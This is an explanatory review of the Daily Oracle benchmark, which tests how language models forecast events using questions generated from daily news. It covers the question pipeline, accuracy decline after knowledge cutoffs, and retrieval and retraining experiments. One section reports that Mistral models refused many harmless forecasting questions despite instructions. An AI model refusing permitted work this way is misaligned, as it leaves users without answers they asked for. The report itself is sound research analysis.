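# Daily Oracle: testing how well language models forecast with questions made from daily news

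## How Daily Oracle turns each day's news into forecasting questions

Daily Oracle is a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, that measures how well large language models forecast events in the news. Hui Dai, Ryan Teehan and Mengye Ren of New York University built it. Every day a program picks a few news articles, a language model turns them into questions in the future tense, and other models try to answer them. Each question has a date, so the researchers can plot a model's accuracy by month and see how it changes as the news gets later than the text the model was trained on.

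A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which, according to its developer, its training data contains nothing. The version of OpenAI's GPT-4 tested in Daily Oracle has a cutoff of April 2023, so its training data should not include events from May 2024. Researchers can ask it to forecast those events and score its answers immediately, because the outcomes are already known. This method, called backtesting, tests a forecaster on events that have already happened but that it should not know about. Backtesting goes wrong when there is leakage, meaning that a question, a retrieved page or the training data reveals the outcome.

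When a benchmark's questions are fixed, the answers eventually end up in models' training data, because developers keep gathering newer text from the web. Forecasting benchmarks become outdated especially quickly. In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) built AutoCast from three public forecasting tournaments, with test questions from mid-2021 to mid-2022. A year after its release, Yan, Seraj and colleagues (2023), in *AutoCast++*, chose not to test newer models on it, because the training data of a model trained on text from after mid-2021 might include the outcomes. This meant that the models most likely to do well could not be tested fairly. A benchmark can avoid this problem if it keeps adding questions drawn from news published after the models were trained.

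### Where the idea came from

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) used the term "temporal generalization" for a model's performance on text dated after its training data. They trained one model on text up to September 2017 and another on the same amount of text that ran through 2018 and 2019, then tested both on predicting articles from those two years. The model trained on older text did up to 16% worse. The gap widened as the articles got further from its training period, and a larger model showed the same decline.

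They measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts the next word. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) wanted to score models' answers instead. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, they argue that outsiders cannot compute perplexity for commercial models whose word probabilities are private, and that worse perplexity does not necessarily mean worse answers to questions people care about.

*ForecastQA* (Jin, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) showed that old news articles are a good source of forecasting questions. Crowdworkers were paid to read articles from 2019 and write questions that would have been forecasts before the article came out. Models could read only articles published earlier. Three more workers then checked that each question could be guessed at from earlier articles but not answered with certainty, which eliminated 31% of the questions. The finished set has 10,392. AutoCast's creators still thought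 many of these questions were nonsensical or ambiguous because the workers had no forecasting experience, so they took 6,707 questions from forecasting tournaments instead.

The benchmark most similar to Daily Oracle comes from *Analyzing Temporal Complex Events with Large Language Models?* by Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), who replaced the crowdworkers with a language model. Their pipeline extracts key points from news articles, turns them into questions, invents wrong answers and then has the model verify the result. Dai and colleagues adapted these prompts but changed the scope. The forecasting part of the earlier benchmark has 6,604 questions, all about conflict and cooperation in the Middle East between 2015 and 2022.

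Daily Oracle generates its questions instead of collecting them from hobby forecasters because collected questions are often poorly defined and unevenly spread over time. Dai and colleagues randomly sampled 50 of the 50,343 questions that Halawi and colleagues had gathered from five forecasting platforms, and found only 28% well defined. "Will Jamaica beat Mexico?", for example, has no date. After filtering, the collection also averages just 26 questions a month before October 2022, too few for a monthly accuracy curve, while Daily Oracle has roughly 520 a month throughout. Dai and colleagues claim only that the language model's questions are more uniform and more evenly spread over time, not that they are better than questions written by people.

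The authors released the paper on 13 November 2024 and gave a talk on the work at a 2024 workshop on adaptive foundation models at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. In July 2025, a revised version appeared in the proceedings of ICML, another major conference in the field.

### From article to question

Daily Oracle generates its questions from the Common Crawl News Dataset, an archive of news pages that grows every day. Dai and colleagues keep English articles from CBS News, CNBC, CNN, Forbes and NPR. All five outlets are American, and the sample questions reflect this, with topics such as Congress, the New York Mets and Apple's share price. For the 2024 version of the paper, they had 1,216,925 articles from January 2019 to September 2024. The questions start in January 2020, and the 2019 articles serve only as reading material for models in a later experiment.

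The budget covers six articles a day. A program picks three at random and takes the other three from the day's biggest stories, which are probably the ones that the most articles cover. To find them, it first turns every article into a list of word weights, using a method called TF-IDF. A word gets more weight if the article uses it often and less if most other articles use it too, so "rideshare" gets a high weight and "Monday" a low one. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN then groups articles with similar lists, treating each group as one story and leaving out articles that resemble no others. The program discards loose clusters, whose articles have little in common, and picks one article at random from each of the three largest that remain.

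GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, then reads each article and writes a summary and one key point, a sentence stating that day's new event. For an advertisement or an opinion column, it should reply "No new event reported", and the article is excluded. Daily Oracle depends on this step because it has no other way to date an outcome. A question's resolution date, when its answer becomes known, is the article's publication date. This is slightly imprecise, because outlets may report the same event on different days. One of the worked examples in the prompt is an article from Wednesday 29 May 2024 about a temperature record Delhi had set on Tuesday, and anyone reading a faster outlet could have had the answer a day early.

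GPT-4 writes four questions from the article and the key point. The prompt has it pretend that today is the publication date and that it is quizzing people from a week or a month ago. Two are True/False questions starting with "Will", one with the answer Yes and one with the answer No, so that random guessing scores 50%. The other two start with phrases such as "Who will" or "How much will" and become multiple-choice questions. Every question must include a date. "How will" and "Why will" are not allowed because they imply that the event has already happened.

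To write a question whose answer is No, the model has to start from an article that mostly reports what happened and come up with something that did not. One published example is whether the prosecution's key witness in the New York hush money trial of April 2024 would be someone other than Michael Cohen.

Most of the prompt's examples deal with hindsight in the wording of questions. Suppose the news is that archaeologists at Pompeii have found violent sketches, probably by young children. The model must not ask whether "the newly discovered" sketches will go on public view, because nobody had heard of them a month ago. It should ask whether such sketches will be discovered at Pompeii by May 2024. The second version is better, but a forecaster can still guess that the answer is Yes, because hardly anyone would ask about children's violent sketches at Pompeii unless some had just been found.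 Patterns like this, which give away an answer without any forecasting, are shortcuts, and banning phrases like "newly discovered" does not remove them.

For the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 also writes three distractors, or wrong options, so a random guess has a 25% chance of being right. Dai and colleagues instruct it to make the distractors "unambiguously incorrect" but plausible, and let it decide how to come up with them. Zhang and colleagues had asked for one distractor based on a misreading of the article, one drawn from a different article and one made up.

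### The filter

In the last step GPT-3.5 scores each question on seven principles, which the authors drew up after reading through early questions by hand:

- Correctness of the answer: the article supports it with full certainty.
- Non-answerability before the publication date: earlier articles allow a guess but do not settle the matter.
- Absence of information leakage: nothing in the question became known only on the day of publication.
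- Objectivity: the answer rests on facts and not on the writer's opinions.
- A clear time element: "by May 2024" will do, "in the upcoming weeks" will not.
- Public interest: the topic matters to more than a few people. (The contents of a photography exhibition do not qualify.)
- Non-obviousness: the answer does more than restate the question.

A question earns 0, 1 or 2 points on each of seven principles and needs at least 13 of the 14 possible points to pass. It therefore fails if it scores 0 on any principle or 1 on two or more.

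This is less strict than it sounds, because the missing point can come from any criterion. A correctness score of 1 means the answer has "minor inaccuracies or missing details", so a question with a slightly wrong answer key can pass. For non-answerability, a question gets two points if people could guess but not answer it beforehand, and one point if they could have "somewhat predicted" the answer without complete certainty. Most guessable questions fit both descriptions, so the scale barely separates its top two grades.

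Dai and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the questions because they considered it the best model available. They used GPT-3.5 to write the summaries and filter the questions, so the weaker model grades the stronger model's questions. They changed the question-writing models in October 2024. Four people rechecked a sample of the scores, and outside researchers have since audited the questions.

### One article, one question

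Dai and colleagues trace one news story through the whole process. On 6 May 2024, Democratic leaders in Minnesota's legislature announced a deal to pay rideshare drivers at least $1.27 per mile and 49 cents per minute, slightly less than the rate the Minneapolis city council had passed. Uber and Lyft, which had no part in the negotiations, replied that they would leave the state if the plan became law.

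GPT-4 used this to write a multiple-choice question asking how Uber and Lyft will respond if the proposed rules become law in Minnesota by May 2024. The correct answer is that they will plan to leave the market. The incorrect options are that they will stay and adjust their prices, work together on an alternative service, or cut back without leaving.

The question does well on most of the seven principles. It has a date, it matters to many people, and the article supports the answer. It was also guessable, since Uber had made much the same threat over an earlier Minnesota bill in May 2023. But the answer is based only on what the companies said they would do. When the article came out, a House committee had yet to hear the amendment, so nobody could know what they would do once it was law. In the same article, the House majority leader, Jamie Long, points out that the companies had threatened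 to leave other states and then stayed. A forecaster who took that seriously might well choose the option in which they stay and adjust their prices, and Daily Oracle would mark it wrong. The word "plan" makes the correct answer barely defensible. The question still tests whether a model can predict a press statement, which is easier than predicting what the companies go on to do.

### A question with an old answer

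The 2024 version of the paper includes eight sample questions, one of which the filter should have removed. That question asks how many US states the path of totality will cross during the solar eclipse of 8 April, "as reported by February 2024". The options are 15, 10, 20 and 6, and the answer is 15.

Astronomers can compute an eclipse's path decades ahead. Espenak (1987) published the *Fifty Year Canon of Solar Eclipses* almost 37 years before the 2024 eclipse. According to NASA's *Solar Eclipses* page, it has maps of every solar eclipse from 1986 to 2035 and tables of coordinates for the paths. A forecaster didn't need those tables, because the press had also described the path years ahead. In August 2017 Newsweek reported that the 2024 eclipse would cross 13 states, and Astronomy's *First look at the 2024 total solar eclipse* (2018) traced the centre line state by state from Texas to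 Maine. The official list in the US National Science Foundation's *The 2024 total eclipse on April 8* has 15 states, including Tennessee and Michigan. Newsweek presumably left out a state or two where the path clips a corner, but 15 is still the nearest option to 13.

The scoring rules cover this case. A question gets zero points for non-answerability if anyone, "even an expert in the field", could find an earlier article that settles it. A zero there limits the total to 12 points, which means rejection, so GPT-3.5 must have given this question at least 1. The phrase about February may have helped because it supplies the clear date that the rules require, but that is the date of the reporting, so the question resolves two months before the eclipse.

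A question like this tests memory. A model with a cutoff in 2021 can answer it from an eclipse table in its training data, and the correct answer then counts towards its forecasting accuracy for February 2024. Many such questions would make models look less out of date than they are. Another of the eight samples has the opposite flaw. It asks in which state the second known human case of bird flu in the US will appear, which reveals that there will be a second case.

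### What the dataset contains

Daily Oracle has 31,510 questions for the years 2020 to 2024, of which 16,783 are True/False and 14,727 are multiple-choice. That is about 17 a day, out of a possible 24 from six articles with four questions each. The other 28% or so are missing either because the article had no new event in it or because the question scored below 13 points. About 77% of the possible True/False questions remain, compared with about 67% of the multiple-choice ones. An article without a new event removes the same number of each type, so the 13-point filter probably explains the difference.

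In the 2024 version of the dataset, 27% of the multiple-choice questions begin with "What will", 21% with "Who will" and 18% with "Which". GPT-3.5 also sorts the questions by subject, including politics, business, sports and the arts, and the mix stays fairly stable over the years. This stability is important for measuring how accuracy changes over time. If the share of sports questions had doubled in 2023, for example, accuracy might have fallen only because sports are hard to predict.

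Daily Oracle also measures how repetitive the news is. For each word, it counts the days out of the past 100 on which the word appeared in a question, then checks whether the word appears again the next day. The chance rises with the count in nearly a straight line, a pattern that the psychologists John Anderson and Lael Schooler found in New York Times headlines in 1991. Because tomorrow's questions are largely about the same people and institutions as last month's, one would expect a model's accuracy to decline gradually after its cutoff rather than drop suddenly.

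It is unclear whether Daily Oracle still adds questions every day. In their plain-language summary for ICML, Dai and colleagues say the benchmark posts new questions daily. In May 2026 the project page still described it as updated daily and had a panel for browsing the questions, but its analysis covered only January 2020 to December 2024 and only the models in the paper. The latest knowledge cutoff the authors list for those models is July 2024.

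## What happened to accuracy between 2020 and 2024

Dai and colleagues tested eight models in the closed-book setting, where a model answers from its training alone, without being given any articles. The three commercial models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The other five were smaller models that anyone can download: Meta's Llama-3-8B, Alibaba's Qwen-2-7B, Google's Gemma-2-2B, and Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B and Mistral-7B. All eight date from 2023 or 2024, so the figures are not a guide to current models.

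The prompt describes the model as an expert forecaster and forbids it from refusing to predict the future. The model must reply with only Yes or No, or with the letter of one option, so it cannot reason in writing before it answers. It also gives no probability, so a correct answer counts the same whether the model was confident or almost undecided. The score is accuracy, the percentage of right answers. Dai and colleagues plot it as a five-month moving average, which smooths monthly swings but also spreads any sudden drop over several months.

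The early part of each curve measures memory more than forecasting. GPT-3.5 has the earliest known cutoff of the eight models, September 2021, and even its training data probably includes many of the outcomes from 2020. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still got about one in five of the 2020 questions wrong. Its cutoff is April 2024, so only its answers about later months are forecasts.

| Model | Question type | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
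|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | True/False | 81.2% | 79.9% | 78.1% | 74.4% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4 | True/False | 69.7% | 66.4% | 60.4% | 60.5% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | True/False | 65.1% | 64.2% | 62.4% | 58.7% | 56.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | True/False | 57.8% | 52.7% | 43.1% | 39.3% | 36.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Multiple-choice | 76.9% | 77.7% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4 | Multiple-choice | 70.6% | 70.6% | 66.8% | 56.4% | 51.0% |
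| Llama-3-8B | Multiple-choice | 52.4% | 54.2% | 50.7% | 47.9% | 46.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Multiple-choice | 57.4% | 57.0% | 50.8% | 47.1% | 45.1% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet led every year on both types of question. GPT-4 was clearly second on multiple-choice questions, but on the 2024 True/False questions it scored only 0.1 points higher than GPT-3.5.

### How large the fall was

Between January 2020 and December 2024, the eight models' average accuracy fell from 64.68% to 50.74% on True/False questions (13.9 percentage points) and from 58.30% to 51.69% on multiple-choice questions (6.6 points). The paper's headline figures, 21.55% and 11.33%, are these drops as percentages of the starting accuracy.

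Neither way of counting accounts for guessing. On True/False questions, where chance accuracy is 50%, the models' lead over chance fell from 14.7 points to less than one, so they lost nearly all of it. On multiple-choice questions, where chance is 25%, their lead fell from 33 points to about 27, a loss of about a fifth.

The True/False result looks worse than it was because Dai and colleagues count refusals to answer as wrong answers. Despite the prompt, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B refused roughly 10% to 30% of True/False questions and 1.5% to 8% of multiple-choice ones. Both refused more True/False questions when the news was more recent. Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B refused less than 5% of True/False questions, and the other four models refused almost none.

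Refusals can push a model's True/False score below the 50% expected from guessing. A model that refuses 30% of the questions and gets 52% of the rest right scores 36%. Mixtral scored about that in 2024, but it was not predicting the opposite of what happened. The average of the yearly True/False figures falls from 64.4% in 2020 to 53.2% in 2024 with the two Mistral models included, and from 66.7% to 57.9% without them. These two models therefore account for about a fifth of the fall, and they are most of the reason the group seems to end up guessing.

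Dai and colleagues defend counting refusals as wrong answers on the grounds that a user who asks for a prediction and gets none has been let down. They attribute the refusals partly to the later stages of training, in which developers discourage uncertain answers. That is a reason to measure refusals separately from forecasting skill, since a model's willingness to answer could change without any change in how well it forecasts. The accuracy curves still slope downward when Dai and colleagues leave the refusals out, so the decline is real, but the Mistral models scored below 50% mostly because they refused to answer some questions.

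### Whether the decline speeds up after the cutoff

According to the paper, accuracy falls gradually in the months before a model's knowledge cutoff and rapidly in the months after it. For each of the five models, out of eight, with a known cutoff, Dai and colleagues compare accuracy with the same time a year earlier, then average these changes separately before and after the cutoff.

| Model (stated cutoff) | True/False, before | True/False, after | Multiple-choice, before | Multiple-choice, after |
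|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (April 2024) | −4.8% | −12.0% | −6.3% | −12.8% |
| GPT-4 (April 2023) | −5.8% | −2.0% | −4.2% | −18.5% |
| GPT-3.5 (September 2021) | −4.3% | −3.4% | +0.1% | −0.5% |
| Llama-3-8B (March 2023) | −2.0% | −6.5% | −2.2% | −1.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B (July 2024) | −1.4% | −5.3% | −4.5% | −2.3% |

The claim that accuracy declines faster after the knowledge cutoff holds strongly for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both types of question and for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. It also holds for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on True/False questions. In four of the ten pairs of model and question type, the decline is milder after the cutoff: GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on True/False questions, and Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions barely changes in either period. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet declines faster after the cutoff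 on both types of question, so the pattern is not a general rule.

These averages are also inconsistent. GPT-3.5's multiple-choice accuracy rises by 0.1% a year before the cutoff and falls by 0.5% a year after it, yet the paper's average for all months together is a fall of 4.25% a year. An overall average should lie between the averages of its two parts. Most of the ten pairs have the same problem, so the "before" and "after" columns cannot simply be dividing up the same set of months. The missing fall appears in GPT-3.5's yearly scores, which drop from 50.4% in 2021 to 44.4% in 2022, right after its cutoff. Perhaps both columns leave out comparisons between a month before the cutoff and a month after it. But that explanation does not fit Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose months after the cutoff can only be compared with months before it, because the data end eight months after the cutoff. I would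 therefore not rely on the exact sizes of these changes.

Dai and colleagues also look at the slope of each multiple-choice curve. They fit a straight line to the first ten months of the moving average, then refit it as they add each later month. Older months count slightly less, by a factor of 0.995 per month. The slope turns from positive to negative in March 2022 for GPT-4, in July for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and in August for Llama-3-8B. For all three, the slope is steepest at some point after the cutoff.

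This is weaker evidence than it seems. With a factor of 0.995, a month from four years ago still has almost 80% of its original weight, so each new line reflects nearly the whole history. If accuracy stayed flat for two years and then fell at a constant rate, the fitted slope would keep getting steeper as new months were added, because the flat years would make up a shrinking share of the data. The slope would therefore be steeper after any cutoff late in the series, even if nothing changed at the cutoff. A line fitted only to the most recent year would be a better test.

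### How reliable the cutoffs are

Comparisons of this kind also need the right date, and developers' stated cutoffs are only approximate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may become unreliable, not to help researchers separate training data from test data. A cutoff may refer only to the main stage of training, and examples of preferred answers collected later may add some newer information. In one of the paper's tests, GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023, answered that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This could have been a guess, since the press was already discussing a November visit in October. If a model's weights do not change after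 release, its release date is the only firm limit on how recent its training data can be.

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, measured cutoffs instead of taking the developers' word for them. They asked dozens of models 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could easily have predicted, scored the answers from 0 to 2, and had an algorithm find the dates at which the average score dropped. Many models had two such dates. Two of the models were the same versions that Daily Oracle tested:

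- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a stated cutoff of April 2024, had drops in September 2023 and March 2024.
- GPT-3.5, with a stated cutoff of September 2021, had drops in September 2021 and April 2022.

This means that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data already had thin coverage of about the last seven months before its official cutoff. Some of its "gradual decline in the recent past" may therefore be the start of the drop seen after the cutoff, and a more accurate date would then show a sharper contrast between before and after. GPT-3.5, by contrast, had partly learned about events in the first six months after its cutoff, so its answers for those months are not pure forecasting. However, Pęzik and colleagues let models answer "I don't know", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 87% of the questions after its second drop, so their method can count caution as ignorance.

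Even the stated cutoff can differ between papers. Dai and colleagues use July 2024 for Gemma-2-2B, while *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses June 2024. Google released the model at the end of July 2024, so July looks more like a release date than a cutoff. Because the data end in December, moving the cutoff by a month or two changes a large part of Gemma's "after" period.

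The end of a model's knowledge is still hard to date in newer models. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the limit of reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of the training data. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) placed the boundary in February 2025. They ask 200 closed-book questions about financial facts for each month and fit a curve that starts at a high level, declines in a straight line and ends at a low level. The boundary is the first month at the low level. This method treats the end of a model's knowledge as a decline with a start and an end, which suits Daily Oracle's curves better than a single date does.

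### The bend in September 2021

Dai and colleagues noticed that the decline gets steeper around September 2021 in all eight models, especially on multiple-choice questions. The yearly averages fit this. Mean multiple-choice accuracy rose slightly from 57.6% in 2020 to 58.6% in 2021, then fell to 54.4% in 2022 and 50.2% in 2023. All eight models did worse in 2022 than in 2021.

September 2021 is GPT-3.5's cutoff, but well before the known cutoffs of the other models. Dai and colleagues suggest that many training collections contain more text from before that date than after it. They also mention that after ChatGPT became popular, websites began to block the programs that gather training data. This second explanation fits the date badly, because articles from late 2021 had already been online for a year when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Blocking would still have hindered later attempts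 to collect them.

The questions could also have become harder. If the news of late 2021 was less predictable or less memorable than that of 2020, which the pandemic dominated, every model's accuracy curve would bend downward at the same time, whatever its training data. The mix of subjects stays fairly stable, but the questions within each subject could still have become harder. Daily Oracle has no group of people answering the same questions each month, which would help to tell the two explanations apart.

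Results from Pęzik and colleagues give some reason to take this seriously. In their test, a dozen models from nine developers first drop in February 2023, although the developers that state a cutoff put it in October 2023 or later. It would be strange for nine developers to have run short of data in the same month. Either they all depend on the same web sources, or the questions changed. However, only GPT-3.5 drops in September 2021. If all developers had much less text from after that date, one might expect a drop then in both benchmarks. But the algorithm detects sudden drops, so it could miss a gradual decline.

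### Two versions, two endings

In the 2024 version of the paper, which has data up to September 2024, average multiple-choice accuracy falls from 58.30% to 44.74%, a relative fall of 23.26%. This is one of the paper's two headline results. In the 2025 version, which adds three months of data, accuracy ends at 51.69% and the relative fall is 11.33%, about half as large. Accuracy must have risen by about seven points between September and December, when the paper's account would predict a further decline because the models' training data were getting older.

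From October 2024, GPT-4o replaced GPT-4 for writing the questions and their wrong options, and GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-3.5 for the summaries and the filter. GPT-4o may have written wrong options that are easier to rule out, which would raise every model's score without any better forecasting. This explanation is an inference from the timing, not a finding of the paper. The True/False results support it, because those questions have no wrong options to write and their accuracy did not recover. It ended December at 50.74%, below the models' average of about 53% for 2024.

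Other explanations are possible. Daily Oracle has only about 245 multiple-choice questions a month, so a single month's average can easily be off by two or three points. The US presidential election also dominated American news that autumn, and the answers to questions about it may have been unusually easy to guess. Researchers could test these explanations by having GPT-4o write new questions from the articles of early 2024 and seeing whether the same eight models do better on them. Until someone runs that test, the multiple-choice decline up to September 2024 is easier to interpret than the figure for the whole period, because one pair of models wrote and filtered all the questions up to that point.

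### Newer models on other tests

The closest evidence about current models comes from benchmarks that do not test forecasting. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports scores by year for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Sol and Luna, on two collections of dated questions. Both models did worse on later material in SCIDOCA, where the task is to give the citations of scientific papers, but better on later material in StreamingQA, which has questions about news articles. StreamingQA has had no new questions since 2021, so all of it predates these models by years. Its results should therefore be compared with the early part of Daily Oracle's curves, where the models are remembering events rather than forecasting them. They show that accuracy need not decline steadily with the date of the news, at least when models can answer from memory.

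## Tests that gave the models newer information

Dai and colleagues offer two explanations for the fall in accuracy. The simpler one is that the model lacks recent facts. If it has never read about a new law or candidate, it has less information to base a forecast on. The other is that the model's internal representations are out of date. It learned how words, names and topics relate from older text, so it may handle newer text badly even when it is given the facts.

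Supplying facts should end the decline if models only lack facts, but some decline should remain until they are trained further if the problem is their representations. Dai and colleagues supplied articles to the models in two ways. They also recommended continued pretraining, the further training of a finished model on newer text, but did not test it. Another team tested it in 2026.

### Five articles from a keyword search

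In the constrained open-book setting, the model receives five news articles along with each question. A keyword search method called BM25 retrieves them from the paper's own news archive. It ranks an article higher the more of the question's words it contains, and rare words count for more. The model receives at most 512 words of each article.

The search includes only articles published before the question's resolution date and no later than a retrieval cutoff set by the researchers. For example, the question about Uber and Lyft in Minnesota resolved on 6 May 2024. With a retrieval cutoff of 1 March, the search includes articles published up to 1 March. With a cutoff in June, it includes articles published up to 5 May. Using a dated archive also avoids some of the leakage that live search engines cause.

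Moving the retrieval cutoff changes the articles but not the questions or the model, so it is a fair test of whether recent facts help. Recent facts clearly helped Mixtral-8x7B on True/False questions. Its accuracy rose as the cutoff moved later, and fell immediately after each cutoff relative to a run with articles up to the day before resolution. Llama-3-8B also improved a lot on multiple-choice questions with cutoffs of September 2023 and March 2024. But when the retrieval cutoff was earlier than the model's knowledge cutoff of March 2023, the model sometimes did worse than with no articles.

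Mixtral's answers to the rideshare question show how retrieval can help. Without articles, it chose the option that the companies would reduce their services, and its explanation called leaving the market entirely "a drastic move". With a retrieval cutoff of 1 March 2024, the search found five articles. Two were from May 2023, one about Uber threatening to cut most of its service in Minnesota and one about the governor vetoing the bill after Uber threatened to leave. The other three covered the Minneapolis council's plans and a drivers' strike. With these articles, Mixtral chose the correct answer, that the companies would plan to leave, as it did when given the source article.

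The most useful articles in this example were a year old. Mixtral came out in December 2023, so its training data could have included the news from May. Retrieval may therefore have helped the model use information from its training data, rather than giving it new information.

Mixtral also refused fewer questions when it was given articles. It refused 14% to 28% of questions without articles, 3% to 15% with retrieved articles and 0.5% to 4.2% with the source article. Because refusals count as wrong answers, part of its improvement comes from answering more often. Excluding refusals did not remove the decline here either.

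Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with retrieved articles than without them. Dai and colleagues suggest that it already knew a lot about world events and that irrelevant articles confused it. The test's design may also have contributed, because Claude could often remember the outcomes of events before its knowledge cutoff, while the articles were published before those outcomes and described what people expected. To save money, the researchers ran this test on commercial models only with questions up to September 2024. That left at most five months after Claude's cutoff, so the result is weak evidence about whether retrieval helps Claude forecast.

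Accuracy still declined over the years with every retrieval cutoff. Dai and colleagues attribute this to outdated representations and gaps in the models' knowledge, but accuracy would probably decline even if the representations were fully up to date. A model's training data can include the outcomes of events from 2020, but for events after its training cutoff the model has only articles written before the outcome. Five articles are also a small sample of the news. In *OKBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that forecasting questions are a poor test of retrieval because often no document contains the answer.

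### The article that contains the answer

The gold article setting avoids this problem by giving the model the article from which GPT-4 wrote the question, so the model only has to read and understand it. Most models answered around 90% of the questions correctly, which suggests that the articles support an answer to most of them. GPT-3.5 did noticeably worse, especially on True/False questions.

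For most models, accuracy still declined as the articles got newer. Dai and colleagues consider this the best evidence for outdated representations, because a model given an article that contains the answer should do equally well whatever the article's date. However, the decline has several other possible causes.

The articles may still leave out facts the model needs. News stories seldom explain who every politician is or what happened last month. A model that lacks this background could misread the story even if its grasp of language is current.

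The questions may also have become worse over time, because the two GPT models that wrote and filtered them until September 2024 had increasingly outdated knowledge. An outdated model might misunderstand an article and produce a wrong answer key, which would lower the score of every model that read the article correctly. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that an outdated question writer could bias the benchmark, but they do not consider this as a possible cause of the drift.

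Newer material can also be harder. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tests nine recent models on puzzles that people posted online. All nine did worse on the newest puzzles than on those from 2020 or earlier. Three of them have a stated knowledge cutoff of June 2026, which covers the newest puzzles, yet Claude Opus 5.5 dropped by 6 points, Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 16 and Grok 4.7 by 24. A lack of recent training data probably doesn't explain those drops. *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?* (2026) reports a similar result for a game of finding links between Wikipedia articles. Language models did worse on articles from 2024, but so did the word-weighting method TF-IDF, which cannot go out of date. The newer articles had fewer links leading to them.

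Researchers can separate these causes by comparing models instead of looking at one model's curve. Lazaridou and colleagues compared their older and newer models because some months have longer articles, which are harder to predict. In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) recommend testing every combination of training period and test period. Dai and colleagues made no such comparison for the gold article setting.

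Two other results suggest that models can read about new events quite well. In *OKBench*, Li and colleagues generated 2,350 questions from a single day's news in March 2025. Given the source article, models with more than about three or four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got nearly everything right. The test can't show a trend because it covers only one day, and its questions ask about facts directly instead of in the future tense, but fresh news was clearly not a serious obstacle. Lazaridou and colleagues looked at words that had been rare or absent in the training data, such as "Novichok". Their model's perplexity (prediction error) was about 695 the first time such a word appeared in an article. It fell to 76 the second time if the first mention was still within the text the model could see, because the model could copy it. A gold article likewise gives the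 model new names to copy.

The drift is therefore only weak evidence that the models' representations are outdated. A better test would be to train a copy of a model further on recent text, give the source articles to both the copy and the original, and see whether the copy's accuracy drifts less.

### Training on newer text

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested the remedy that Dai and colleagues had recommended on six open models from the OLMo2, Llama and Gemma families, with one to eight billion parameters. Five had a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, and the sixth, Gemma-3-1B, had a cutoff of August 2024. They trained each model further on web pages collected after its cutoff, up to June 2025. They used about six billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They tested the models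 before and after this training on Daily Oracle questions from January 2020 to June 2025, without giving them any articles.

Their main measure is Macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It is the plain average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, such as Yes. The F1 score for Yes is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the model's Yes answers that are correct, and recall R is the share of questions with the answer Yes that the model gets right. Macro-F1 penalises a model that favours one answer. If half the correct answers are Yes, a model that always answers Yes has an accuracy of 50% but a Macro-F1 of only 0.33.

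Macro-F1 rose by an average of 0.043 on questions from after the original cutoff and 0.027 on questions from before it, improving in five of the six models in each case. OLMo2-7B gained the most on the newer questions, 0.09, while the smallest Llama model lost 0.01. The researchers report the best of several training settings for each model, which makes small gains look larger. But three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family also improved on both sets of questions without any such tuning.

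Macro-F1 can rise much more than accuracy. On the newer True/False questions, Gemma-3-1B's Macro-F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.60, but its accuracy rose only from 56% to 60%. Much of the Macro-F1 improvement came from the model dividing its answers more evenly between Yes and No.

The gain on old questions is surprising, since the training text was all collected after the cutoff. Öncel and colleagues counted how many individual answers changed. By this count, OLMo2-7B gained 16.7 points on old True/False questions and only 12.2 on new ones, which suggests that it gained more than new knowledge. However, in the paper's accuracy table, the same model rose from 62% to 69% on old questions and from 54% to 63% on new ones, a larger gain on the new questions. The net count should equal the change in accuracy, so the two sets of figures cannot both be right for the same version of the model. OLMo2-1B is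 a safer example because both sets of figures show a gain of roughly 7 points on old True/False questions and 4 or 5 on new ones.

Öncel and colleagues attribute this to how web archives work. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in the new text had never appeared in an earlier crawl. The rest were known pages crawled again, so the models also revisited old material. The multiple-choice results are more consistent with the models having gained new knowledge. Five of the six models gained more on the new questions than on the old ones, as measured by the number of changed answers.

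The researchers also wrote questions from pages published after all the training text. Macro-F1 rose by 0.028 on these, again in five of six models. Only these questions test whether the updated models forecast better. The other "after-cutoff" questions no longer tested forecasting, because the new training text might describe the outcomes. About 1% of the questions came from articles in that text, but other pages in it could cover the same events.

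The 0.028 is almost equal to the gain on old questions. This suggests that much of the improvement does not depend on having read about the events. It might come from better general knowledge, more recent background or more balanced answers, and the experiment cannot separate these causes.

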